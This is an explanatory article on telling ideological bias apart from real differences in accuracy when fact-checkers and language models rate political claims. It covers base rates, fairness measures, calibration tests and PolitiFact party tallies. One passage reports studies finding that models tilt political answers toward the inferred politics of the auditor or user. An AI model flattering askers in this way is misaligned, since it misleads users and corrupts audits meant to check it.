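# Telling ideological bias apart from real differences in accuracy between political groups

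## A gap in error rates and its four possible explanations

Ideological bias in fact-checking means judging claims by their political side instead of by the evidence. It is hard to detect from results alone, because an unbiased checker will also find more falsehoods on one side if that side makes more false claims. Suppose a language model reads a large set of political statements and marks 38% of one party's statements as false, against 24% of the other's. Either a fair model or a badly slanted one could produce those percentages, so a procurement officer or a platform's moderation team can't use them alone to decide whether the model is fair.

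Some US officials now have to make this judgment. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), federal agencies must require both "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" of the language models they buy. The memo lists vendors' own bias evaluations among the documents an agency may ask for, but it sets no figure for an acceptable gap between parties. If one party really makes more false claims, a buyer who takes neutrality to mean equal rates for both parties can get it only by accepting a less truthful model. The dispute continues, and *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported the US vice president's latest complaint on 1 December 2026.

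Two studies have found gaps like this. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined Community Notes, the programme on X in which users write corrections to posts. A correction appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, notes passed this test on 13,658 posts by Republicans and 5,911 by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. *@Grok Is This True?* examined Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that check posts at users' request. The chatbots agreed with each other only 52.6% of the time, but both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often.

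### Claims, flags and truth labels

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, unlike an opinion or a policy preference. A *flag* is a verdict by a judge (a person, an organisation or a model) that a claim is false. An evaluator checks a flag against a *truth label*, the verdict that the evaluation treats as correct, although whoever produced that label can be wrong. A group's *base rate* is the share of its claims that are actually false.

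Some models give a probability instead of a verdict. Such a model has good *calibration* if its probabilities match outcomes, so that 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely to be false are in fact false. *Ideological bias* is a difference in how a judge treats claims that comes from the claims' political side and not from evidence about their truth. The bias doesn't have to be intended, since a model can pick up a political lean that none of its developers wanted.

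Separating claims from opinions is harder than it seems. In an example from *Fact-opinion differentiation*, "the unemployment rate is too high" is an opinion, while "the unemployment rate is 10.5%" is a claim, even if it is false because the real rate is 3.7%. In the 2019 survey behind that study, 45.7% of respondents did no better than guessing when they sorted twelve statements into fact and opinion. The more polarised respondents were, the more they saw their own party as holding the facts and the other as holding opinions. Someone with that habit who assembles a test set can bias it before any judge sees the claims.

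Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) offer a workable rule in *AFaCTA*. A statement counts as a factual claim if it explicitly presents something verifiable, with enough detail to guide a search for evidence. "MIT is one of the best universities according to the QS ranking" meets this rule much better than "MIT is a good university". Sentences that mix opinion and fact also count. "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID", for example, contains a claim that a checker can test. The rule also separates whether a claim is verifiable from whether it is worth checking, which depends much more on the politics of the person choosing. Even so, two trained annotators who applied the rule to governors' speeches reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.69 before discussing their differences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

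Opinions need a different standard of fairness from factual claims. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) proposes that a neutral answer on a controversial issue wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping their approval in balance. That seems a sensible target for a question about abortion law, but it would be a poor one for a claim of fact, since both groups can approve of a false statement and a true one may please only one of them.

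### Two invented parties

Party A makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. Party B also makes 1,000, of which 400 are false. For both parties, a model misses 20% of the false claims (its *miss rate*) and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones (its *false positive rate*).

- Party A: 80% of 200, plus 10% of 800, is 160 + 80 = 240 flags, or 24%.
- Party B: 80% of 400, plus 10% of 600, is 320 + 60 = 380 flags, or 38%.

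These are the percentages from the opening case, and the model that produced them is even-handed. The whole gap of 14 percentage points comes from the parties' base rates. But the parties are invented, and the example assumes certain knowledge of which claims are true, which no real evaluator has. Without that knowledge, an evaluator would have only the two figures, 240 and 380.

### Four ways to reach 38%

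**The groups differ in accuracy.** *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that if one side shares more misinformation on social media, a neutral policy will punish that side more. Unequal punishment alone therefore doesn't show that a platform is biased. To show that a given platform is unbiased, an evaluator still has to rule out the other three explanations one at a time.

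Renault and colleagues tried to do so for Community Notes. They checked whether Republicans simply post more, and found that Democrats posted more in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts. If the gap arose because Democrats write most of the notes and target their opponents, requiring agreement across camps should shrink the Republican share. Instead, it grew from 60% of the posts with proposed notes to 70% of those with notes rated helpful. This is fairly good evidence but not conclusive, because a note can also fail for being badly written or badly sourced, and a run of weak notes on Democratic posts would produce the same rise.

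**Someone selected the two parties' claims differently.** Suppose Party B makes 5,000 claims and 1,000 are false, which gives it the same 20% base rate as Party A. Whoever builds the test set picks 1,000 of the 5,000, favoring outrageous ones, and ends up with 400 false claims. The model still treats both parties equally, but it flags 38% of the Party B claims in the test set.

Selection can differ even within one platform. *Request a Note* (2025) compared the posts that X users asked to have checked with those that Community Notes contributors went on to annotate, and found that the party mix differed markedly. Partisan choices by either group could explain the difference. Contributors may also have preferred posts that were easier to assess. That preference is not political in itself, but it could easily change the party mix if one side's falsehoods are vaguer.

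**The truth labels are wrong more often for one side.** An evaluator can count flags without labels, but needs them to check whether the flags were right, and a developer may also train the model on them. Suppose each party makes 200 false claims, but the people who write the labels also mark 200 of Party B's true claims as false. A model trained on these labels flags 80% of the 400 Party B claims labelled false and 10% of the 600 labelled true, or 380 in total. When scored against the same labels, this model looks exactly as fair as the even-handed one.

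Labellers need not be partisans for this to happen. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowd workers overestimated the truthfulness of statements from the Australian Labor Party, while statements from US Republicans and Democrats got similar ratings on average. The workers' own politics had no detectable effect. (To "overestimate", of course, presupposes a reference verdict that is itself right.)

**The judge treats the sides differently.** Here each party again makes 200 false claims, and the labels are correct. The model catches 80% of the false claims on both sides but wrongly flags 27.5% of Party B's true claims and 10% of Party A's. Party B therefore gets 160 correct flags and 220 wrong ones, for a total of 380.

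A possible real case comes from Germany. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models with loaded political questions, which treat a false claim as already accepted. Among the cases where GPT held a strong and correct belief about the matter, it rejected false claims about the far-right AfD most often, at 56.94%. Its rejection rate did not rise steadily with its knowledge, which suggests a general reaction to the party. But the second-highest rate, 51.58%, was for Die Linke, at the other end of the political spectrum. Greater caution about parties with extreme positions would fit those two rates about as well as a bias against the right.

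| Explanation | Party B's claims in the set that are really false | Where the flags come from | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 400 | 80% of 400 + 10% of 600 | 380 |
| Selection | 400, though only 20% of all Party B's claims are false | 80% of 400 + 10% of 600 | 380 |
| Labels | 200 | 80% of 400 labelled false + 10% of 600 labelled true | 380 |
| Treatment | 200 | 80% of 200 + 27.5% of 800 | 380 |
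| Accuracy and treatment together | 300 | 80% of 300 + 20% of 700 | 380 |

The bottom row is probably closer to what evaluators see in practice. Party B is less accurate than Party A, and the model also flags Party B's true claims at twice the rate it flags Party A's. An even-handed model would have flagged 240 + 70 = 310 of Party B's claims, or 31%, so half of the 14-point gap reflects accuracy and the other half reflects bias. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the gap is bias than whether the model is biased.

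The explanations can also cancel each other out. In the original population, Party B made 400 false claims. If the model favors Party B and catches only 45% of them, it flags 180 false claims and 60 true ones, or 240 in total. The model then flags 24% of each party's claims, so anyone who checks only for equal rates will pass it, even though it misses 220 of Party B's false claims and only 40 of Party A's.

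### Who speaks, whom the content favours, who is asking

So far "side" has meant the party that made the claim, but a claim's content can also favour a party. When a Democratic senator says that crime fell under a Republican governor, the content favours Republicans, and a biased judge might react to either the speaker's party or the content.

Confusing who made a statement with whom it mentions can reverse a finding. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), which covers US fact-checks from 2008 to 2023, reports that false statements were 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats than true ones were. This figure is based on whom the statements mention, and presumably many of the false statements about Democrats came from their opponents. If so, counting by speaker and counting by mention would show opposite gaps in the same archive.

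To separate the effect of the speaker from that of the content, researchers hold one fixed and vary the other. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) tested posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties on a language model playing various kinds of voters. The model saw each post under each leader's name and with no name. Adding the name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the right-wing party Vox, reduced support for a post the most. But Abascal's own posts also received the least support when shown without a name, and this difference in content was larger than the effect of any name. The study measured support rather than judgments of truth, so evaluators can use its method but can't infer from its results how a fact-checking model would behave.

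*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) made a similar comparison for judgments of truth. Models judged statements alone, then with the speaker's name, party, or both. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now well out of date, were most accurate with the statement alone. A high flag rate for Republicans on that test set would reveal little about the models by itself, because 62% of its Republican statements are labeled false.

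The asker is the easiest of the three to forget. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put standard political questionnaires to six leading models and changed only the identity of the person asking. The models' answers changed, much as people's survey answers change with the interviewer. An audit may therefore partly measure the model's inference about who is running the audit. The effect looks small among real users. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. With the memory feature on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. Those answers were about candidates and policies, and verdicts on specific claims may shift less or more.

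### The order of the checks

An evaluator who finds a gap should ideally check the measure first, then the selection of claims, then the labels, and finally the judge's treatment of the parties. The measure comes first because the same model can show a gap on one measure and none on another. The even-handed model above flags 24% of one party's claims and 38% of the other's, but its false positive rate is 10% for both. The selection of claims comes next because a lopsided set can produce a gap that comes from the collector's choices. The labels come third because computing a false positive rate requires them.

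An evaluator generally has to check the other explanations before testing for unequal treatment, because comparing a judge's mistakes across parties requires a sound measure, a fair set of claims and labels that err equally on both sides. One exception is to change the party's name on a claim and check whether the verdict changes. This test requires no truth labels, so an evaluator could start there. But a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the name may still be more lenient toward the kinds of claims one party tends to make.

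## What unequal base rates do to flag rates, error rates and calibration

Much of what researchers know about choosing a measure comes from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a US defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reproduces figures showing that 44.9% of the black defendants whom police did not rearrest had a higher-risk label, against 23.5% of the white ones. ProPublica called this bias. Northpointe, which made the tool, answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both had their facts right. Police rearrested 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones, and with base rates that far apart, an imperfect tool whose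 labels are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates. The same arithmetic applies to two parties that make false claims at different rates.

### Four measures

A judge has *equal flag rates* if it flags the same share of each party's claims. It has *equal error rates* if its false positive rate (the share of true claims it flags) and its miss rate (the share of false claims it doesn't flag) are each the same for both parties. It has *equal precision* if its flags are correct equally often for both parties. It has *calibration within each group* if its stated probabilities match outcomes for each party taken separately.

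Equal flag rates are the easiest measure to rule out. As Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, even an all-knowing judge fails this measure when base rates differ. In the invented example, such a judge flags 20% of Party A's claims and 40% of Party B's. To flag 30% of each, it would have to flag 100 of Party A's true claims and let 100 of Party B's false ones pass. Chouldechova allows that equal rates may suit hiring or admissions, where a law may call for them. It's hard to think of a comparable reason to flag both parties' claims at the same rate.

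The other three measures are all plausible, and they conflict.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a party that makes N claims, of which a share p are false. The judge's correct and wrong flags are then:

- correct flags = N × p × (1 − miss rate)
- wrong flags = N × (1 − p) × false positive rate

Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, so (1 − precision)/precision is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the second line by the first gives:

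(1 − precision)/precision = [(1 − p) × false positive rate] / [p × (1 − miss rate)]

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

**false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)**

This holds for any judge and any set of claims, as long as the judge flags at least one false claim. The judge can't change p/(1 − p), the odds that a claim is false, which are 1/4 for Party A and 2/3 for Party B. If precision and the miss rate are the same for both parties, Party B's false positive rate must be 2.67 times Party A's.

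Two models show the conflict. The *equal-errors model* is the even-handed one from the earlier example. For Party A, 160 of its 240 flags are right, a precision of 67%. For Party B, 320 of its 380 flags are right, a precision of 84%. The *equal-precision model* has the same miss rate of 20%, but 80% of its flags are right for each party. It makes 200 flags on Party A and 40 are wrong, so it wrongly flags 5% of the party's 800 true claims. It makes 400 flags on Party B and 80 are wrong, so it wrongly flags 13.3% of that party's 600 true claims.

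| | Equal-errors model: A | Equal-errors model: B | Equal-precision model: A | Equal-precision model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 24% | 38% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 5% | 13.3% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 67% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are false | 5.3% | 12.9% | 5% | 13.3% |

Party A can object to the equal-errors model because a third of its flags on Party A's claims are wrong, compared with a sixth of its flags on Party B's. The equal-precision model gives Party B grounds to object, since it wrongly flags Party B's true claims far more often than Party A's. Neither model needs to use party affiliation to produce these differences. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) argues that, in realistic circumstances, a tool whose output would stay the same if a person's group changed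 will fail both equal error rates and equal precision. An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore make either model look biased or fair, and should commit to a measure beforehand.

When base rates differ, an imperfect judge can have equal precision and equal error rates for both parties only if its precision is 100%, which makes the false positive rate zero for everyone. For example, a judge could flag only claims that are certainly false and miss 20% of falsehoods on each side. Even then, 4.8% of Party A's unflagged claims would be false, compared with 11.8% of Party B's. Real judges can get close to this by flagging only the clearest cases. At a precision of 95%, with misses still at 20%, the false positive rates are 1.1% for Party A and 2.8% for Party B. The ratio between them is as large as before, but the judge wrongly flags far fewer true claims.

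### The same conflict for probabilities

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for judges that state probabilities. For political claims, their three conditions are calibration within each party, the same average stated probability for both parties' true claims, and the same average for both parties' false claims. The last two are versions of equal error rates. A judge can meet all three conditions only if the parties have equal base rates or the judge predicts perfectly. A judge can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

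A short proof follows from the way Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, restate the problem. If a judge is calibrated for a party, its average stated probability across all that party's claims equals the base rate p. Write t for its average on true claims and f for its average on false ones. Then p × f + (1 − p) × t = p, which rearranges to:

t = p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)

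For Party A this is t = 1/4 × (1 − f), and for Party B it is t = 2/3 × (1 − f). The same t and f can satisfy both equations only if f = 1 and t = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, so they would not conflict.

For example, a *two-score model* could rate every claim either 10% or 60% likely to be false and be calibrated for both parties. It gives the 60% rating to 200 of Party A's claims, of which 120 are false, and to 600 of Party B's, of which 360 are false. The rest get 10%, and a tenth of those are false for each party. The average rating for true claims is 15% for Party A and 30% for Party B. If the model flags every claim it rates above 50%, its precision is 60% for both parties, but its false positive rate is 10% for Party A and 40% for Party B.

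Pleiss and colleagues show that an evaluator can combine calibration with one equal error rate, but the best method is crude. The evaluator randomly chooses claims from the party where the judge does better, and replaces the judge's rating of each with that party's average rating. In the two-score model, false claims get an average rating of 40% for Party A and 55% for Party B. Equalising those averages would mean replacing all of Party B's ratings with 40%. This method can't equalise the averages for true claims, because even giving all of Party A's claims the same rating would raise its average only to 20%, still below Party B's. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be better to choose only one of the two goals.

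Weakening calibration only sometimes removes its conflict with equal error rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) replaces calibration with a looser requirement, that average ratings differ between groups by as much as the base rates do, and shows that the conflict remains. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies a weaker relative of calibration, called Spanning, that can coexist with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

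### Is an unequal false positive rate unfair?

Long argues that it isn't, at least not in itself. Suppose a teacher marks papers from two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrong, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrong. So 10% of the papers that deserved an A in Section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in Section 2.

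One of those four students complains that the grading was unfair to Section 2. Long replies that the student has no reason to prefer Section 1, where the teacher would have applied the same rubric and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. The student can complain about the mistake, but not about how the section was treated. Long then supposes that the teacher is slightly harsher on Section 1 and gives it 12 Bs, a quarter of them wrong. A student should now prefer to be in Section 2, but Section 1's false positive rate rises only to 15%, still far below Section 2's 40%, so comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that Section 2 is treated worse.

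Long also objects that, when ratings are calibrated, equalising error rates usually means setting a different threshold for each group. To bring the two-score model's false positive rate for Party B down to 10%, someone would have to flag only 150 of Party B's 600 claims rated at 60%, while still flagging all 200 of Party A's. The other 450 Party B claims would go unflagged while equally doubtful Party A claims were flagged, which is ideological bias by definition. Outsiders often can't see a checker's thresholds and have to infer them, with some difficulty, from which claims get checked.

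I think this result should make an evaluator hesitate before demanding equal rates. But Long goes too far in claiming that a calibrated tool always has a higher false positive rate for the group with the higher base rate. That follows if precision and miss rates are equal across the groups, but it can fail otherwise. If Party B's 400 falsehoods were so blatant that a model rated them all at 100% and the party's other statements at zero, Party B's false positive rate would be zero, whatever Party A's rate was.

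Hedden describes a case in which base rates are equal but error rates still differ. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the judge predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads. Among the 10 people in each room whose coins land tails, the judge wrongly predicts heads for 3 in Room A and 4 in Room B. Among the 10 whose coins land heads, it wrongly predicts tails for 1 in Room A and 4 in Room B. Precision also differs, at 75% in Room A and 60% in Room B. The judge is fair to both rooms, and the rates differ because Room A's coins are easier to predict. If one party makes clear numerical claims and the other makes vague ones, a fair judge will probably show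 a similar gap.

#### The reply for honest speakers

Under the equal-precision model, a Party B politician who says only true things has a 13.3% chance of a wrong flag on each claim, against 5% for an equally honest member of Party A. Over ten claims, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 76% for the Party B politician and 40% for the Party A politician. The difference comes from other people's false claims, and it could get an honest speaker suspended on a platform that suspends accounts after a few flags.

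A principle from legal philosophy fits this complaint. In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil defend a right of innocent defendants not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on similar charges. Applied to honest speakers instead of innocent defendants, this right is close to a requirement of equal false positive rates.

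The risk of a wrong flag depends on whose information we use to calculate it. Long uses the judge's. The judge doesn't know which claims are true, so any two claims it rates 60% likely to be false carry the same 40% chance of a wrong flag. An honest speaker starts from the fact that the claim is true, and the chance that a true claim gets flagged differs between the groups. Both calculations are correct. A judge can act only on the evidence it has, which favours Long's view, but honest speakers in the group with the higher risk still bear the burden.

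Unequal risk is also not always unfair. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a burglar who leaves size 10 footprints. Only innocent people who wear size 10 risk a wrongful conviction on that evidence, but the police do not wrong them by relying on it. Di Bello and O'Neil likewise accept eyewitness, trace and motive evidence, but object to evidence from a defendant's profile. In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) go further and deny that a profile is any evidence that the defendant committed the specific crime.

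That distinction carries over to politics fairly well. Suppose a judge flags a true Party B claim because it cites a website known for inventing statistics. The speaker has been unlucky, but the judge relied on something about the claim. If the judge flags it because of the speaker's party, an honest politician is penalized for colleagues' falsehoods and has a much stronger complaint. The false positive rate alone can't distinguish these two cases. Whether the speaker's party can ever count as legitimate evidence is a question for tests that change the party on a claim.

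So a gap in false positive rates is best treated as a reason to investigate. Long accepts this much, since such a gap can be a symptom of bad calibration, and many wrong flags in one community may do more harm than the same number spread more widely. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) similarly argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives isn't itself unfair but gives reason to suspect unfairness. In the equal-errors model, both parties have one percentage point of wrongly flagged true claims for every two points of missed false ones, so the ratio gives no cause for suspicion. In the two-score model, the ratio is 1 to 4 for Party A and 4 to 1 for Party B, which is a reason to investigate even though the model is calibrated. Signal detection theory provides the further tools needed to separate a judge's skill from its readiness to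 flag.

### A calibrated judge that never reads the claim

Hedden concludes that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven statistical measures that fairness might require. Even if that's right, passing it proves little, because a judge can pass while ignoring what the claims say. For example, a *party-average judge* rates every claim from Party A 20% likely to be false and every claim from Party B 40%. It is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of Party A's claims and 40% of Party B's are false. Pleiss and colleagues call this kind of judge a trivial classifier.

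If this judge flags everything above 30%, it flags all 1,000 of Party B's claims and none of Party A's. It therefore wrongly flags Party B's 600 true claims and misses Party A's 200 false ones. The judge still passes a calibration test, even though its flags split entirely by party.

The party label needn't be an explicit input. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, retells a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores loan applicants only by zip code. Black and white applicants within a zip code default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank chose zip codes to disadvantage black applicants. A language model could do something similar, without anyone intending it, by relying on slogans or vocabulary that one party favours.

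Hedden considers a harder version in which the coins have no labels and the judge knows only each room's average. To be calibrated, the judge must then base predictions on the room. Hedden would rather let the judge use group membership than give up calibration. That may be right when nothing else is known, but a political claim nearly always comes with something to check, such as a statistic or a vote record.

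Calibration has two further limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports an argument by Lily Hu that a score calibrated for one pair of groups won't be calibrated for every group its subjects belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. A model might be calibrated for each party overall but rate Party B's immigration claims as too likely to be false and its tax claims as not likely enough. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test within major topics. The test also depends on accurate labels. Long notes that COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending but can be checked only against rearrest, so biased policing could hide a miscalibrated score. Partisan truth labels could hide miscalibration in a fact-checking model in the same way.

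Failing the test doesn't always show that a system is unfair either. Fleisher describes a city that gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, because removing the paint is cheap and missing it can poison a child. Black and white homeowners' houses differ in risk, so the same score means something different for each group, but no homeowner has a reasonable complaint. Fleisher concludes that all these measures provide evidence about fairness, to be weighed with whatever else is known about the system, but that none of them defines it.

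### Testing calibration by group

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Calibration *within* groups requires ratings to match outcomes in each party, while calibration *between* groups requires only that claims with the same rating are false equally often in both. If claims rated 70% likely to be false turn out false half the time in both parties, the model is overconfident, but equally so for each. A test that pools the parties can miss both kinds of failure. In the paper's example, 100 released prisoners have a score of 80% and exactly 80 reoffend, so the score looks right, but 80 of the 81 men reoffend and none of the other 19 prisoners do.

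The basic tool is a reliability table. For each party, an evaluator groups labelled claims into bands by the model's stated probability that they are false, then compares that probability with the share of claims in the band that are false. The table below does this for the two-score model and for a *slanted version*, which raises the probability for 200 of Party B's claims from 10% to 60% because of the party's name. Twenty of those 200 claims are false.

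| Stated probability | Party A | Party B, two-score model | Party B, slanted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 claims, 10% false | 400 claims, 10% false | 200 claims, 10% false |
| 60% | 200 claims, 60% false | 600 claims, 60% false | 800 claims, 47.5% false |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Brier score of the party-average judge | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Improvement on the party average | 25% | 25% | 4% |

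The slant shows up in the second row, where 60% means 60% for Party A but only 47.5% for Party B.

The Brier score measures the quality of the stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a claim is false and the outcome, coded as 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. At a stated probability of 60%, a false claim contributes (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and a true one contributes (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better. The score is *proper*, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. The party-average judge looks well calibrated in the reliability table, but its Brier score is worse than that of an equally calibrated judge that can also tell true claims from false ones within each party.

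Raw Brier scores aren't comparable between parties, though. The two-score model gets 0.12 for Party A and 0.18 for Party B without any bias, because Party B's base rate is nearer to 50%, which makes its claims harder to predict. It is fairer to compare each score with the score from predicting the party's average for every claim. The two-score model improves on that baseline by 25% for both parties, while the slanted version improves on it by only 4% for Party B. Even this comparison can mislead if one party's claims are vaguer, as in Hedden's two rooms, so anyone who finds a gap in improvement needs to check the reliability table before calling it bias.

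If an evaluator tests ten bands separately at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference when none exists. The evaluator can avoid this by running a single test, which fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a claim is false from its stated probability, then checks whether adding the party improves the prediction. Chouldechova reports that Flores and colleagues used logistic regression to check COMPAS.

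#### How many claims

Small gaps need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, r₁ and r₂, at the 5% level, an evaluator needs roughly this many claims *of the relevant kind* from each party:

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

A false positive rate uses only true claims and a miss rate uses only false ones, so an evaluator has to label many more claims than the formula gives. The last two columns below use the running example's base rates, and the calibration row also uses the two-score model's bands.

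| Gap to detect | Relevant claims per party | Labelled claims needed: A | Labelled claims needed: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, 10% against 15% | 680 true | 850 | 1,140 |
| False positive rate, 10% against 13% | 1,770 true | 2,210 | 2,950 |
| Miss rate, 20% against 23% | 2,940 false | 14,700 | 7,350 |
| Share false in the 60% band, 60% against 55% | 1,530 in the band | 7,650 | 2,550 |

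Miss rates are harder to estimate for the more accurate party, because it has fewer falsehoods to count. Even the COMPAS samples look small for checking calibration at each score. Chouldechova had 2,454 white defendants across ten scores. An even spread would put about 245 at each score, leaving a margin of about six percentage points either way on each reoffending rate. Chouldechova plotted the 95% intervals and called the tool "approximately" calibrated, which is about the strongest claim those numbers can support.

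These figures assume that claims are independent, but political claims rarely are, because politicians repeat their own lines and their colleagues'. If a test set has ten claims from each speaker and the errors on one speaker's claims have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs 1.9 times as many claims for the same precision. It helps to count a repeated talking point once and to compute margins of error with claims grouped by speaker.

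The same arithmetic applies to findings of no difference. Suppose a vendor tests 200 claims from each party, finds a false positive rate of 10% for both, and reports no significant difference. At the base rates used here, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about seven percentage points either way, so the test can't rule out a model that wrongly flags one party's true claims 50% more often than the other's.

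## How claims get into fact-check collections

A judge's error rates describe only the claims someone chose to collect. In US politics, researchers often take those claims from PolitiFact, the country's largest fact-checking organisation, which the journalist Bill Adair founded in 2007. PolitiFact rates each statement on a six-point scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False (formerly Barely True), False, and Pants on Fire (for ridiculous claims). People have counted these ratings by party since at least 2009, and Republicans have repeatedly received worse ratings. The meaning of these counts depends on how PolitiFact picked the statements.

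### The party counts

The political scientist Eric Ostermeier published a much-cited early count of PolitiFact's ratings on the blog Smart Politics in February 2011. It covered 511 statements rated between January 2010 and January 2011. Current and former officeholders made 379 of them, including 191 by Republicans and 179 by Democrats. PolitiFact rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, against 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier noted that PolitiFact explained how it rated statements but not how it chose them, and he suspected that it was seeking out Republican falsehoods.

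The same count also covers commentators and groups outside elected office, where the results fit this suspicion less well. PolitiFact rated 29% of the conservatives' statements in this group False or worse, and 31% of the liberals'. A checker hostile to conservatives in general should have been harsher on them here too. But this group accounts for only 85 statements, and adding the Barely True ratings reverses the order, to 50% for conservatives and 41% for liberals.

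In 2013 the Center for Media and Public Affairs, a research group at George Mason University, counted 100 PolitiFact checks from the first months of Barack Obama's second term. PolitiFact had rated 32% of the Republican claims and 11% of the Democratic ones False or worse. The sample held 54 Republican and 46 Democratic claims, according to HuffPost's *PolitiFact Rates Higher Percentage Of Republican Claims As False, Study Finds*. The study was thin. When Poynter (2013), the journalism institute whose newspaper then owned PolitiFact, asked for the full study, the Center replied that the press release was the study. Poynter's reporter counted 113 rulings in the same period. The Center had also included three statements by Wayne LaPierre, the head of the National Rifle Association, because it considered the group aligned with a party. Even if all three were rated false, dropping them would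 lower the Republican figure only to about 27%.

Adair replied in an email to Poynter that PolitiFact rates specific claims and doesn't try to measure which party tells more falsehoods. "We are journalists, not social scientists," he wrote. PolitiFact used news judgment to choose statements, considering whether they were timely, provocative or repeated, and whether readers would wonder if they were true.

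Adair later took part of this back. In a 2024 interview with the newsletter Faked Up, Adair admitted lying to a television caller in 2012 by saying that PolitiFact didn't keep score, when it did keep tallies for each politician. Adair also said in the interview that Republicans lied more. According to Adair's figures, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rising ‘epidemic of political lying’* (2024), 55% of the Republican statements PolitiFact checked from 2016 to 2021 were false, compared with 31% of the Democratic ones. PolitiFact still chose those statements by news judgment, so this tally is no better a guide to the parties' overall accuracy than Ostermeier's.

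Conservative critics have continued to count PolitiFact's ratings by party. NewsBusters' *'Nonpartisan'??* (2025), from the blog of the Media Research Center, found 68 PolitiFact checks of Republican officials and 23 of Democratic ones between January and May 2025. PolitiFact rated 58 of the 68 Republican checks Mostly False or worse, and 9 of the 23 Democratic ones. Donald Trump accounts for 24 of the Republican checks, all rated Mostly False or worse. Without him, the Republican share falls from 85% to 77%, still about twice the Democratic share. The blog repeated the count for June to October in NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) and for early 2026 in NewsBusters' *Zero Lies!* (2026).

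The table gives each count as the share of checked statements that PolitiFact rated Mostly False (or Barely True) or worse. The 2010–11 row comes from Ostermeier, the 2013 row from the Center, and the rest from the Media Research Center's blog.

| Period | Republican checks | Democratic checks | Republican share on the false side | Democratic share on the false side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 – January 2011 | 191 | 179 | 53% | 25% |
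| January – May 2013 | 54 | 46 | 52% | 24% |
| January – September 2024 | 107 | 75 | 82% | 41% |
| January – May 2025 | 68 | 23 | 85% | 39% |
| June – October 2025 | 62 | 21 | 84% | 19% |
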